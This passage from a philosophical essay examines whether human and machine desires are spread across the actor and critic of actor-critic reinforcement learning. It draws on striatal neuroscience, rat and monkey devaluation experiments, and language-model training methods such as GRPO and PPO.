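Desires to *do* something are more complicated, because grinding beans is an action and a critic stores values only for situations. A Q-learner would have a value for grinding. An actor would instead have a preference for it, which is not an expected value because only the differences between preferences matter.

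If the actor instead stores advantages, the expected value of an action is the critic's state value plus the actor's advantage for that action, and neither part contains this sum alone. If valuing an action is a way of desiring it, this desire would be spread across the critic and the actor, as premise 2 requires. But no step in the learning cycle requires adding the two numbers, so it is doubtful that the learner attributes this expected value to the action at all.

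According to de Font-Reaulx's summary, Sripada's *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025) holds that minds contain simple, nonconceptual representations that track expected value and steer behavior. A pure critic tracks expected value but does not steer behavior, because it only trains the part that does.

In a later talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes value representations as predictions of the total future reward from taking a particular action. Someone who identified desires with these representations would therefore look for action values, which a standard actor-critic lacks.

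Haas suggests that philosophers may eventually do better to replace the idea of desire with reward and expected value. Instead of asking where desire is, they would then ask separately where the brain assigns reward and where it predicts reward.

### What corresponds to reward in a person

Theories that appeal to reward also need to explain what reward is in a person. An engineer can specify how much reward a program gets for each outcome, but nobody does this for a human. At a symposium in May 2026, Sripada and de Font-Reaulx gave incompatible accounts of human reward.

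For Sripada, the reward function sets an agent's aims, the things it seeks for their own sake. Learning can improve how the agent pursues those aims but cannot change them, because they define what counts as success. Yet people come to care about things that biology could not have specified. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions football team. Biology gives the fan a tendency to value companionship and displays of athletic skill. He becomes attached to the team by watching games with his father and friends, and the team itself then becomes a source of reward signals.

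De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in a person can be both the signal that drives learning and the target of learning. The signals that drive learning should be simple and innate, like those that food and injury produce. But if such signals were also the target, science and love would only be means of getting more of them, and the best life might consist of pressing a button that produced them. If reward instead consisted in achieving goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem, we would have to explain how we learned those goals, and that learning would already need a target.

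His solution, which he calls evidentialism, is that reward signals are evidence about something else, "basic value", which he defines by its role in the mind without assuming that anything in the world corresponds to it. The brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, the pleasant taste of a donut is evidence that eating it is worthwhile. Other evidence can count against this, so someone who reads that the donut has 600 calories may want it less.

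De Font-Reaulx's model can keep the critic's standard updating rule. In the standard model, the reward r both trains the critic and defines what the critic should predict. In de Font-Reaulx's model, a hidden quantity defines what the critic should predict, and each reward signal is a noisy observation of that quantity. In simple cases, the critic's estimates still converge on the correct values if the signals are right on average, but not if they are systematically wrong, as when sweetness produces the signal but healthy eating is what matters.

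Sripada considers whether agents with different reward functions could learn the same aims, just as people who start with different beliefs can reach the same conclusion if they get enough evidence. He rejects this because a reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for beliefs, not to the initial beliefs, and learning does not revise its own standard. De Font-Reaulx can agree that the standard stays fixed, because in his model basic value never changes, but he denies that reward signals are the standard.

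On Sripada's account, what a person wants for its own sake depends on the source of reward, which is also where Schroeder located desire. De Font-Reaulx treats the source of reward as more like a sense organ and locates desire in the learned estimates of value. A stored policy does not determine what a person wants on either account.

### Desires that represent a goal

Wanting water seems to involve representing water, but a pure actor-critic doesn't have to represent water at all. A state value of 0.9 could come from water, food or money. An action preference contains even less information about outcomes. A philosopher who thinks that a desire must represent the thing desired will therefore look for a planner, whose model of the world includes outcomes.

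In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) draws a similar line between kinds of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. His distinction concerns agency rather than desire, but if a desire must be able to give its owner a reason to act, the distinction suggests that a planner can have desires and a pure actor-critic cannot.

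The dorsomedial striatum helps rats adjust their behavior when an outcome loses its value, so part of a real planner may well be dorsal. If we assume that the dorsal striatum is only an actor, though, the planner has to be somewhere else. Its model of the world might still be in one area and the current value of outcomes in another. The desire would then be spread across those areas, rather than between the ventral critic and the dorsal actor.

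### Desire as a cluster of roles

Goldman (2017), in *What desires are, and are not*, rejects the search for a single job that defines desire. He proposes a list of criteria that together are enough for a paradigm case of desire, although none is necessary or sufficient by itself. He argues that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory fails to give necessary or sufficient conditions and explains less than a cluster of criteria does. He also argues that psychology can keep the concept of desire without reducing it to a description of the nervous system.

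The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of typical features of desire includes tendencies to pursue a thing, to take pleasure in it, to believe that it is good, and to notice reasons for having it. In the thirsty person, the actor produces the tendency to reach for the water. The critic's prediction of something good is the closest thing in the model to seeing the water as good. Other systems make the drink pleasant and keep drawing attention to the glass. Together, these components have enough of the features to be a paradigm desire for water, though none of them does alone.

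This is distributed realization, but it only partly supports premise 2, which says that the critic and the actor together realize the desire. The cluster also includes pleasure and attention, which depend on other parts of the brain. And since no single criterion is necessary, the desire might survive the loss of either the critic or the actor. Without a critic, a person who had already learned to reach for water would still reach for it, enjoy it and keep thinking about it, which may be enough for a desire, even if it is no longer a paradigm case.

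Someone who shares Schroeder's method could accept all these facts and still deny that desire is distributed. Pober explains that the method identifies a mental state with a single natural kind in the brain. If a term turns out to cover two kinds, as "jade" covers two minerals, scientists should stop using it in their explanations. A critic and an actor store different things and do different jobs, so unless they form one system of a recognizable kind, scientists should stop using the term "desire" too.

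The version of the cluster view that ascribes desires to the whole organism does not divide them among brain parts either.

The answer in the table's last column is a clear yes only for the version that places the cluster inside the brain. Every answer in that column assumes that the ventral-dorsal mapping is exact.

| Theory of desire | Where it places desire | Is desire spread across the critic and the actor? |
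|---|---|---|
| Reward theory | Source of reward, in the orbitofrontal cortex and hypothalamus | No |
| Revised reward theory | Critic | No |
| Action-based, with desire as a simple disposition or function | Actor | No |
| Action-based, with actions guided by beliefs | Planner | No |
| Pleasure-based, with desire as a disposition to feel pleasure | Systems for imagination and pleasure | No |
| Pleasure-based, with pleasure as dopamine release | Prediction error | No, although the signal reaches both |
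| Valuational theory | Source of reward, critic or action values | Usually not, but possibly if the actor stores advantages |
| Desire as learned value, with reward as evidence | Critic or action values | No |
| Desire as a represented goal | Planner | No, although the planner may have several parts |
| Cluster of roles inside the brain | Actor, critic and other systems together | Yes, but not across these two alone |
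| Cluster of roles ascribed to the whole organism | No particular part of the brain | No |

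## Whether a division of labour makes a desire distributed

Premise 2 is that the critic and the actor together realize a human desire. Most theories of desire place it in the critic, in the actor or outside both, but premise 2 can be supported without relying on any one of these theories. A more general argument for it starts from what desires explain.

### The argument from two jobs

The thirsty person's desire for water explains why they reach for the glass now. It also explains why getting the water makes them more likely to reach for it next time, since an outcome they didn't care about would not have that effect. If the ventral-dorsal mapping is right, different parts of the brain do these two jobs. The critic makes the predictions that learning depends on, and the actor selects the reach. A state realizes a desire only if it plays the desire's whole role. Neither part does this alone,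 so the desire must consist of both.

The actor learns as well as acts, so the two jobs are not fully separate. Learning also depends on the source of reward and the dopamine cells. Reaching depends on the arm muscles, but these, like the eyes, are not part of the desire.

Philosophers sometimes distinguish a mental state's core realizer from its total realizer. In the earlier example of pain, the core realizer is the firing of certain nerve fibers, and the total realizer also includes the wiring that lets this firing cause distress and wincing. The argument from two jobs shows that the total realizer of a desire has several parts, but hardly anyone would deny that. Premise 2 is interesting only if the actor and the critic both belong to the core.

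### A rat with an outdated policy

An invented case helps test this. A rat has learned to press a lever, which turns on a light, and water then drips into its mouth. Suppose the rat is a pure actor-critic with the same settings as before (α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9). While the rat is thirsty, water is worth 1, so the light has a state value of 1. The rat's preference is 3 for pressing and 0 for doing anything else, so it presses 95% of the time. The sight of the lever therefore has a value of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

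The rat then drinks its fill, and water becomes worth 0 to it. The experimenter keeps the lever out of the rat's reach, turns on the light and delivers water ten times. Each time, the critic lowers the light's value by a fifth, until it reaches 0.11. The rat could not press the lever during these trials, so its preference for pressing is still 3. When the lever returns, the rat still has a 95% chance of pressing it, although its critic now gives the light almost no value.

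The rat's value estimate has changed, but its policy has not. Pressing corrects the policy slowly. The first press produces an error of 0.9 × 0.11 − 0.86 = −0.76, which lowers the chance of pressing again only to 93%.

### Causes of a desire and parts of it

The critic may train the actor without being part of the desire, just as a piano teacher may be the reason a pupil plays well without being part of the pupil's skill. The pupil can play when the teacher isn't there. The rat is like a pupil who keeps playing a piece the old way until the next lesson, although the teacher has changed her mind about how to play it.

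It can be hard to tell a cause of a mental state from a part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem in the dispute about pleasure and the brain's reward system. The reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it causes pleasure. Carolyn Morillo's view that this activity *is* pleasure fits these findings, but so does the view that it is one cause of pleasure. Other evidence favours the second view. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats without it can still enjoy tastes.

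In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a general test called mutual manipulability. To show that a component's activity is part of what a larger system does, it is enough to show that changing either one's activity changes the other's. A piano teacher fails the test because, although better teaching changes how the pupil plays, getting the pupil to play has no effect on a teacher who is at home.

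Critics objected that the second half of the test makes no sense as an experiment. Baumgartner and Casini explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) that any change to the whole must come with a change to some of its parts. An experimenter therefore cannot change the whole first and then see whether the parts change.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by treating the whole as a process that runs from an input to an output. Their main example is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Three results together would show that a certain neuron is part of this process:

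- When researchers silence the neuron and touch the worm's head, the worm does not back up normally.
- When they stimulate the neuron, the worm backs up.
- When they touch the head and the worm backs up, the neuron is active.

The activity must also be of the same kind in each experiment. If a touch makes the neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, stimulating it with a steady train of impulses would not show what the bursts do. When all these conditions hold, Craver and colleagues conclude that the neuron's activity lies causally between the touch and the retreat. On their account, this makes the activity part of the process.

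The outcome of the test depends on which process we choose. The table applies it to the critic of the lever-pressing rat.

| Experiment on the critic | Process: performing a learned press | Process: learning to press |
|---|---|---|
| Silence it | The rat presses as before | The rat does not learn to press, because no reward comes until after the light |
| Raise its prediction artificially | This does not make the rat press | Raising the light's value strengthens the press that turned the light on |
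| Record its activity | It responds to the lever | It responds to the lever and the light |

The critic passes the mutual manipulability test for learning but not for performing. The actor passes for both, and the source of reward and the dopamine cells also pass for learning. The test therefore cannot settle whether the critic is part of a desire until we decide whether having a desire involves only acting in certain ways or also learning in certain ways, and theories of desire disagree about this.

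A component that fails the test could still be part of the process. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals. It is part of the mechanism, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating it. Removing one kidney may also have no visible effect, because the other takes over. Baumgartner and Casini object that a test of this kind can never exclude anything, so it can't show where a mechanism ends. Their objection matters less for the pure actor-critic, because we know its design. Once learning stops, the critic's value can no longer affect the choice, so the critic is not on the causal path from the lever to the press.

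We know much less about the wiring of a brain, so we have to rely more on the test. Baumgartner and Casini show that when the three experiments take place under different background conditions, a component can pass all of them even if influence never travels all the way through it. This is a risk for research on the striatum, which combines silencing in rats and mice with stimulation in monkeys doing other tasks. To show that the ventral striatum lies on the causal path between seeing an offer and accepting it, researchers would need all three results from the same task.

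The best reply to the teacher comparison is that the critic, unlike a teacher, is always present in the same animal as the actor, where it evaluates the results of the actor's choices. A pianist's ear is a closer comparison. A pianist who suddenly could not hear wrong notes could still play a familiar piece, but we might well count a good ear as part of the skill. If a desire, like a skill, includes the ability to correct itself, the critic could be part of the desire even though the actor can work without it for a while.

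### What is at work when someone chooses

Even if that reply is right, the ability to correct an action may play no role while the person is choosing it. The thirsty person's occurrent desire is the one that moves the hand now. In a pure actor-critic, the critic adds nothing to that movement, so it seems not to be part of the occurrent desire.

Real brains may also use some values mainly for learning. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022), rats chose between two ports. Each choice led to one of two further ports 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. One further port gave water often and the other rarely, and these reward rates swapped without warning. The rats therefore chose between one pair of ports but had to learn the values of another pair.

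The researchers recorded 477 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster, in the orbitofrontal cortex. The expected value of the port where water might come affected 36% of them. Only 7% reflected the difference in value between the two choices, and 13% the value of the chosen one. Silencing the area when the rats found out whether they would get water made their next choices less well planned, but silencing it while they were choosing had no detectable effect.

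Rats whose orbitofrontal cortex was silenced at the time of an outcome still used that outcome normally in their next choice, but they made less use of the two outcomes before it. A simulated learner showed the same pattern when Miller and colleagues weakened the old value that it combined with each new reward, but not when they weakened the values it used to choose. They conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies predictions to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. This resembles a critic's job, although the orbitofrontal cortex is outside the striatum and the rats were planning rather than following a stored policy.

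Other researchers believe that values in this area do guide choices. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* sets out this view, which draws on recordings of monkey neurons that reflect the value of each offer. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that disrupting the area in mice and monkeys has altered decisions on the same trial. They suggest that the area may help an animal revise its policy, which could happen between trials in one task and during deliberation in another. If so, some learning would happen while the animal is choosing, and the objection would not apply to deliberate decisions.

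The best reply for the pure actor-critic appeals to standing desires, which people have even when those desires are not affecting them. Some philosophers deny that these are real desires and regard them as mere dispositions to produce occurrent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a counterexample, in which Nora is delighted to notice a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen. The natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new teas, although she was not thinking about it. A standing desire for water could likewise include a readiness to learn from getting water. The critic would then be part of the desire even when idle, as tuning pegs are part of a guitar although they do nothing during a song.

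This reply defends only part of premise 2. It allows the actor and critic together to realize a standing desire, but the actor alone would still realize the desire that moves the hand. The reply also gives at least as good a reason to include the source of reward as to include the critic. Without a critic, a drink still strengthens the action just before it, but a learner with no source of reward learns nothing good about water from the drink.

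The rat's actor is set to press the lever, while its critic is set to weaken that tendency as soon as a press turns on the light. This makes the reply look stranger, because if both belong to one standing desire for water, one part of that desire is set to weaken the other.

### Disagreement between the parts

If the actor and the critic realize a single desire, that desire should have a single strength. But the critic's low value for the light suggests that the rat hardly wants water, while the rat's 95% chance of pressing suggests that it wants water a great deal. It seems more natural to say that the rat has two states, a low valuation and a strong habit.

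We already describe some human conflicts as involving two desires rather than one desire with mismatched parts, as when a smoker craves a cigarette but hopes to quit. In *When will's wont wants wanting*, Dayan (2021) explains conflicts between short-term temptations and long-term goals using distinctions from reinforcement learning, including those between Pavlovian and instrumental control and between planning and relying on stored values.

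Devaluation experiments have found similar mismatches in real rats. When a lever's appearance signals food, some rats go to the lever and others to the food cup. *Basolateral Amygdala to Nucleus Accumbens Communication Differentially Mediates Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that the rats that went to the lever touched it about as often after eating their fill of that food as after eating their fill of another. The food had probably lost value, because when rats in a similar experiment were offered a choice, they ate less of the food they were full of (*Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway*).

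Disrupting communication between the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens core made the lever-approaching rats sensitive to the food's lower value. It removed that sensitivity in the rats that went to the food cup, which normally have it. The mismatch between value and behavior therefore depended on a pathway into the ventral striatum, so it was not simply a disagreement between a ventral critic and a dorsal actor.

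Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, produced a mismatch in monkeys by silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Five monkeys learned that some pictures led to one food, such as peanuts, and others to a second food, such as M&M's. They then ate one of the foods until they were full and chose between pictures for the two foods. Normally they shifted toward the pictures for the food they had not just eaten.

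The researchers silenced either area 11, toward the front of the orbitofrontal cortex, or area 13, farther back. They did this either before the meal or between the meal and the choices.

| Area silenced | Before the meal | After the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Area 13 | Smaller shift (p = 0.005) | No effect |
| Area 11 | No effect | Smaller shift (p = 0.012) |

Area 13 therefore seems to help update the food's value, and area 11 helps apply the new value to the pictures. When area 11 was silenced after the meal, the monkeys had apparently registered that the food was worth less, but their choices of pictures did not fully reflect this. In a separate check, three monkeys who could see both foods reliably chose the one they had not filled up on, even when either area was silenced.

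The drug should have lasted for hours, so it is puzzling that silencing area 11 before the meal did not also disrupt the later choices. Murray and colleagues suggest that other prefrontal areas took over, perhaps because area 11 had never received the new value.

Someone who holds that the desire is a single state can reply that the parts of one thing may fall out of alignment. If a clock's hour hand points exactly at three while its minute hand points at six, it is still one clock, though a faulty one. The hands form a single display because gears normally keep them aligned. The prediction error links the actor to the critic in a similar way, so their disagreement might be a delay within one state.

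In the rat, though, the link between critic and actor is weak. It corrects the preference for pressing only when the rat presses, and may never correct it fully. If the rat stays full and can keep pressing, it will still press at least 70% of the time by the time the critic has learned to expect nothing from the lever, because the errors shrink to zero before the preference does. If pressing takes some effort, the preference will continue to fall, but slowly. A mismatch that can last indefinitely counts against treating the actor and critic as parts of a single desire, in the way that a clock's hands are parts of a single display.

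The rat has a prediction and a habit that no longer match. It would also be wrong to call these two rival desires about water, since neither the rat's critic nor its actor represents water.

The case does not rule out that a thirsty rat's actor and critic share a desire when they agree, but agreement alone would not make the desire shared. Someone's belief that it often rains agrees with their habit of carrying an umbrella, but the belief and the habit are still two states.

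### Three claims about where desire is

It is easy to confuse premise 2 with two weaker claims:

- **Many areas:** a human desire involves many areas of the brain.
- **No single realizer:** no one area realizes the desire by itself.
- **Actor and critic:** the actor and the critic together realize the desire.

The claim about many areas could be true even if one area realized the desire and the rest were only its causes and effects. The claim that there is no single realizer could be true even if the actor and the critic were minor parts of the desire, or not parts at all. Premise 2 is the last of the three claims, and evidence for the other two can count against it.

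Research on the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex clearly supports the claim about many areas. *The drive to strive* describes an experiment in which Wellman and colleagues silenced part of the amygdala in monkeys. Silencing it while the monkeys ate disrupted their shift away from a devalued food, but silencing it after they had finished did not. Area 13, in the prefrontal cortex, showed the same pattern. *Mediodorsal thalamus is required for discrete phases of goal-directed behavior in macaques* reports that part of the thalamus also contributes, but only in certain phases of that behavior.

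The evidence from people points the same way but is less direct. Koszeghy and Passecker cite work suggesting that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex supports commitment to a goal. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* reports brain scans in which activity in that area tracked how rewarding the chosen option was compared with the others, while activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, another prefrontal area, tracked how much people could learn from their choice. These findings are correlations, so we cannot tell from them whether either area is part of a desire or only responds to one.

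The monkey experiments also give some support to the claim that there is no single realizer. If wanting peanuts includes both keeping track of what peanuts are worth and using that value to choose, then area 13, area 11 and the amygdala each do only part of this. But silencing provides only one of the three results that Craver and colleagues require, and area 13 was no longer necessary by the time the monkeys chose. Someone who thinks that only the occurrent desire matters could treat area 13, like a critic, as a cause of the desire.

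The same findings count against premise 2. The monkeys changed their choices of pictures as soon as they were full, which a planner can do but a pure actor-critic cannot. Areas 11 and 13 and the amygdala therefore seem to support something more like a planner. If human desires usually guide choices this way, the actor and the critic are at most two of several parts of a desire.

The striatum may still be involved, but not as one actor and one critic. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* reports that, in two monkeys, silencing the pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex to the caudate impaired the ability to revise the values of items from direct experience, while silencing the pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex to the thalamus impaired the ability to infer new values from the rules of the task. Both are ways of updating values, so the difference between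 them does not match the difference between evaluating and acting.

A defender of premise 2 could widen its terms, so that "critic" covers the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and anything else that evaluates, and "actor" covers everything that helps select an action. The premise would then be easier to accept, but it would no longer be about the ventral and dorsal striatum, or about two components that learn from the same prediction error. It would be only the claim that some parts of the brain evaluate and others select, which is also true of a brain that plans.

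## Whether the human case carries over to artificial agents

The case for premise 2 is weak, but a looser claim could still matter for machines. If some human desires extend over several brain systems, whether or not those systems are an actor and a critic, this could support two very different conclusions about programs.

If even one human desire extends over several brain systems, a desire need not sit in a single component. This answers the objection that a program cannot want anything because separate parts evaluate and act, so no component holds the desire.

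The strong use generalizes from the human case to any agent with an actor and a critic, and holds that such an agent has a desire spread across them. For this to apply to a program, human desires would have to be distributed *because* the parts involved are an actor and a critic, the program's parts would have to be similar in whatever way matters, and the program would have to have desires in the first place.

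The modest use doesn't depend on the striatum. The monkey experiments in which one area of cortex updated a food's value and another applied it would support the same argument, if both areas are part of the desire. But the modest use only removes a reason to deny that programs have desires. It doesn't give a reason to think they do. It also won't persuade someone whose theory places each desire in one component, because that person will reject the human example too.

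### A borrowed resemblance

The resemblance between brains and actor-critic programs makes the strong use appealing, but it arises partly because neuroscientists describe the brain in terms taken from programs. Engineers had built the pole-balancing program by 1983, and modelers then looked for its two parts in the basal ganglia. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, notes that researchers now widely use ideas from reinforcement learning to explain how humans and other animals learn values and select actions.

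Borrowed ideas can still be tested. Nobody designed the error formula to fit recordings from dopamine cells, so the close match between them is real evidence. But several predictions of the ventral-dorsal mapping failed. The resemblance is therefore strongest for the teaching signal and weakest for the separation into two parts, which the strong use depends on.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, describe "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" inside language models, which they named by analogy with the brain. But neuroscientists had already used a formula from machine learning to interpret dopamine cells, so the shared names are not independent evidence of a shared design.

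Even a perfect match between brains and programs would show only that they learn in the same way. What people do, say and feel makes us confident that they have desires, and did so long before anyone measured a prediction error. A shared learning method would mean that programs have desires only if that method is what makes a human state a desire, and on many theories of desire it is not.

### Critics that disappear after training

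Many programs have both an actor and a critic only while they are learning. According to *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), the standard practice is to discard the critic after training and use only the actor.

Some critics could not be kept after training anyway, because the information they use is no longer available. *EVOL* (2026) describes a program that recommends which concepts a student should study and in what order. During training, the critic receives a simulated student's updated mastery after each step. The actor receives only the student's initial mastery, the step number and the concepts already chosen, because the finished program has to work without the simulator.

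A critic like this is more like a teacher than a part of the program. It has information that the actor never gets, and it is gone by the time the program advises real students. Deleting it changes none of the program's recommendations. A defender of the strong use would have to say that the deletion removed part of the program's desire without changing what the program does. It is simpler to say that the critic helped produce whatever desire the program has.

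Steve Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that people have one learning process for facts and plans and another for desires, and that both run "every second of your life". The best reason for counting a critic as part of a human desire was that a standing desire may include a readiness to learn from getting what one wants. Many deployed programs have no such readiness because their developers have fixed the stored numbers, so this reason for thinking a desire is distributed does not apply to them.

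### Language models trained without a critic

Developers often train large language models without a critic. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it acts as a policy that selects tokens. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same problem several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

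Suppose the model answers a math problem 16 times and gets 4 answers right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer scores +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. (The original version also divides these scores by the standard deviation of the rewards.) Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely. The average serves as the baseline, as the critic's V did in the two-option example, but the model does not store or learn to predict it.

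Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. Interest in critics has since revived. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a critic, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

The critic helped most when each update drew on few attempts. In one set of runs, language models learned to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, the models trained with a critic scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than those trained without one. With 2,048 attempts, all the models scored within 0.6 points of one another, and training without a critic took 18–29% less computation.

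These last models are a problem for the strong use. They started as copies of the same model and ended with the same components and nearly the same scores. The only relevant difference is that a critic helped to train some of them, and it plays no part in the finished model's work. If these models want to complete their tasks, it is hard to see why the desire would be spread across two parts in some of them and not in the others. The critics also had access to each task's grading tests and target result, which the models did not, so the critics' estimates were not the models' own assessments of how a task was going.

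Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that a model trained without a critic may still use information about value. Training adjusts a network by passing a signal backward through its calculations. Asadulaev and colleagues show that, in an idealized model with continuous choices, this signal equals, on average, the rate at which expected future reward changes with the model's earlier state.

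In a real language model the match is only approximate, because the signal cannot pass through the random choice of a token. It can partly bypass that choice through attention, which lets the model draw on earlier text when it processes later text. But this value information is a temporary signal in the same network that holds the policy, not a second component, and it disappears when training stops.

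Xu and colleagues looked for something more lasting by training a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which are the value neurons. The dopamine neurons are those whose activity tracked sudden changes in the chance of success from one paragraph of the model's reasoning to the next.

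One model normally solved 75.2% of a set of math problems. Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer reduced this to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. In a separate test on one layer, switching off the value neurons also impaired other kinds of reasoning but hardly affected the recall of facts. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity, which could make switching them off especially damaging.

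If the results hold up, the value neurons are not a critic of the kind in the ventral-dorsal mapping, because switching them off ruins the model's reasoning, while deleting a pure critic after training leaves choices intact. They seem to be part of the machinery that produces the answer. Predicting success is also different from wanting it. A student's correct judgment that she is about to fail an exam is not itself a wish to pass.

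### Programs that consult values when they act

Some programs do use a critic when choosing an action. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actor learns only to imitate recorded actions. When the program has to act, the actor proposes several actions and the critic ranks them, so removing the critic would immediately change the program's behavior. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* proposes using both the actor and the critic to search through possible actions.

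In the imitation design, both parts help to produce the action, but not in the way the brain mapping describes. Prediction errors never trained this actor, so its proposals reflect which actions were common in the data, not which ones led to reward. The proposals limit what the program can do, but that doesn't seem to make them part of a desire. If the program has a desire, the critic is the more natural place for it.

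*Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) removes the actor, partly because a separate actor takes time to catch up with the critic's latest values. The rat that kept pressing for water it no longer valued had the same problem. The paper's program instead starts with random noise and refines it step by step into an action, guided by how the critic's value changes with the action. Without an actor, the program cannot have this mismatch, but it also has no second component for a desire to be spread across.

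Planners that use a value network are more like people making deliberate choices. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns a model of its game and uses it to search through possible moves. One output of its network identifies promising moves, and another estimates the value of the positions they would lead to. Both affect which move it chooses. Butlin thinks programs of this kind can act for reasons.

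A planner of this kind supports the modest use well, because several functions contribute to a choice as the program makes it. It gives less support to the strong use. The world model matters as much as the other two functions, but a division into a ventral critic and a dorsal actor leaves it out. The suggested moves and the value estimates also come from one network, so they may share most of their machinery even if a diagram shows the actor and critic as separate systems.

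### An argument that needs no brain mapping

The strong use also assumes that programs can have desires, and Tan defends this assumption in an undergraduate thesis written at Brown University in 2019. Tan starts from the reward theory and uses two examples to show that neither action nor pleasure is essential to desire:

- The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", creatures that hope for sunshine and dread storms but cannot move. They seem to have desires without any disposition to act.
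- In an experiment, people with a history of heroin addiction pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that gave them no pleasure. Tan concludes that something can be a reward without being pleasant.

Tan then has to show that a program can represent a reward at all, and uses a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On this theory, an internal state represents something if the system reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances, a process such as learning made it reliable, and the system exploits a correlation between the state and what the state represents. A trained pole-balancing program rights the pole whichever way it tips, it learned to do so from feedback, and it uses the prediction error to correct its estimates.

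Finally, Tan argues that the number r works as a reward because of its place in the error formula. The program subtracts the predicted reward from r, so a larger reward than predicted makes the action more likely. If it subtracted r from the prediction instead, actions that brought less than predicted would become more likely.

None of this requires a critic in the ventral striatum or an actor in the dorsal striatum, because desire depends on the learning signal, whether neurons or something else implement it. Tan appeals to neuroscience only to support the reward theory, arguing that the midbrain dopamine system is a common cause of learning, action and pleasure.

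The argument doesn't require an actor and a critic either. In Tan's version of the program, the critic estimates the reward for each action and the actor uses those estimates to choose, which makes the program more like a Q-learner than a standard actor-critic. This doesn't affect the argument, which concerns r, because every reinforcement learner has something like r. If Tan is right, a language model can desire things while learning by GRPO. Tan's argument therefore supports the claim that some machines have desires, but not that those desires are distributed.

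The argument has a gap between r and a desire *for* something. It gives some reason to think that r represents an amount of reward. But to desire an upright pole, the program would also have to represent the pole's being upright as the source of that reward, and Tan says much less about this.

The reward theory also implies that a finished program would have no desires once a developer switched off learning, because nothing could then contribute to a learning signal. This is surprising, since the program would balance the pole as well as before.

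Butlin's 2022 article proposes a way to avoid this result. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of agency, on which a system acts if it has learned to respond to a feature of its environment through an internal state that indicates that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a program that learned to label images from correctly labelled examples and does not seem to pursue any goal.

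Butlin therefore adds that an agent must produce some outputs because of what they lead to later, such as giving up a small reward now to reach a larger one. Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of behavior, but AlexNet's training cannot. On his account, goals depend on a history of learning. A program still has that history after learning stops, so it could presumably keep its goals too. His main example of a reinforcement learner is a Q-learner that plays Atari games, so goals of this kind do not require an actor and a critic.

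### Desires as learned values

On Byrnes's view, desires can also outlast learning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he compares a model-based learner to an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent rates an event at 10 points but the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the rating. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it may change the ratings of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. In a program, the ratings are learned predictions of reward and the demon is the learning rule.

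On this view, the agent's desires are in its learned values, not in the reward signal, and the agent need not want reward as such. A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Later, they learn that certain brain activity predicts the same rewards. This doesn't make them desire the brain activity, because the candy already predicts the rewards, as in blocking experiments.

Byrnes and Tan therefore disagree about a program whose values have stopped changing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses switching off the process that updates an agent's desires while the agent keeps learning facts. Byrnes expects the agent to keep its existing desires and act on them, whereas on the reward theory, ending that process would end the desires.

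On Byrnes's view, the desires of some actor-critic programs would be in the actor, not the critic. He counts as a desire whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both. The values in a model-based learner fit this definition because the learner uses them to choose among plans. A pure actor-critic chooses its actions using only its policy, which is the actor.

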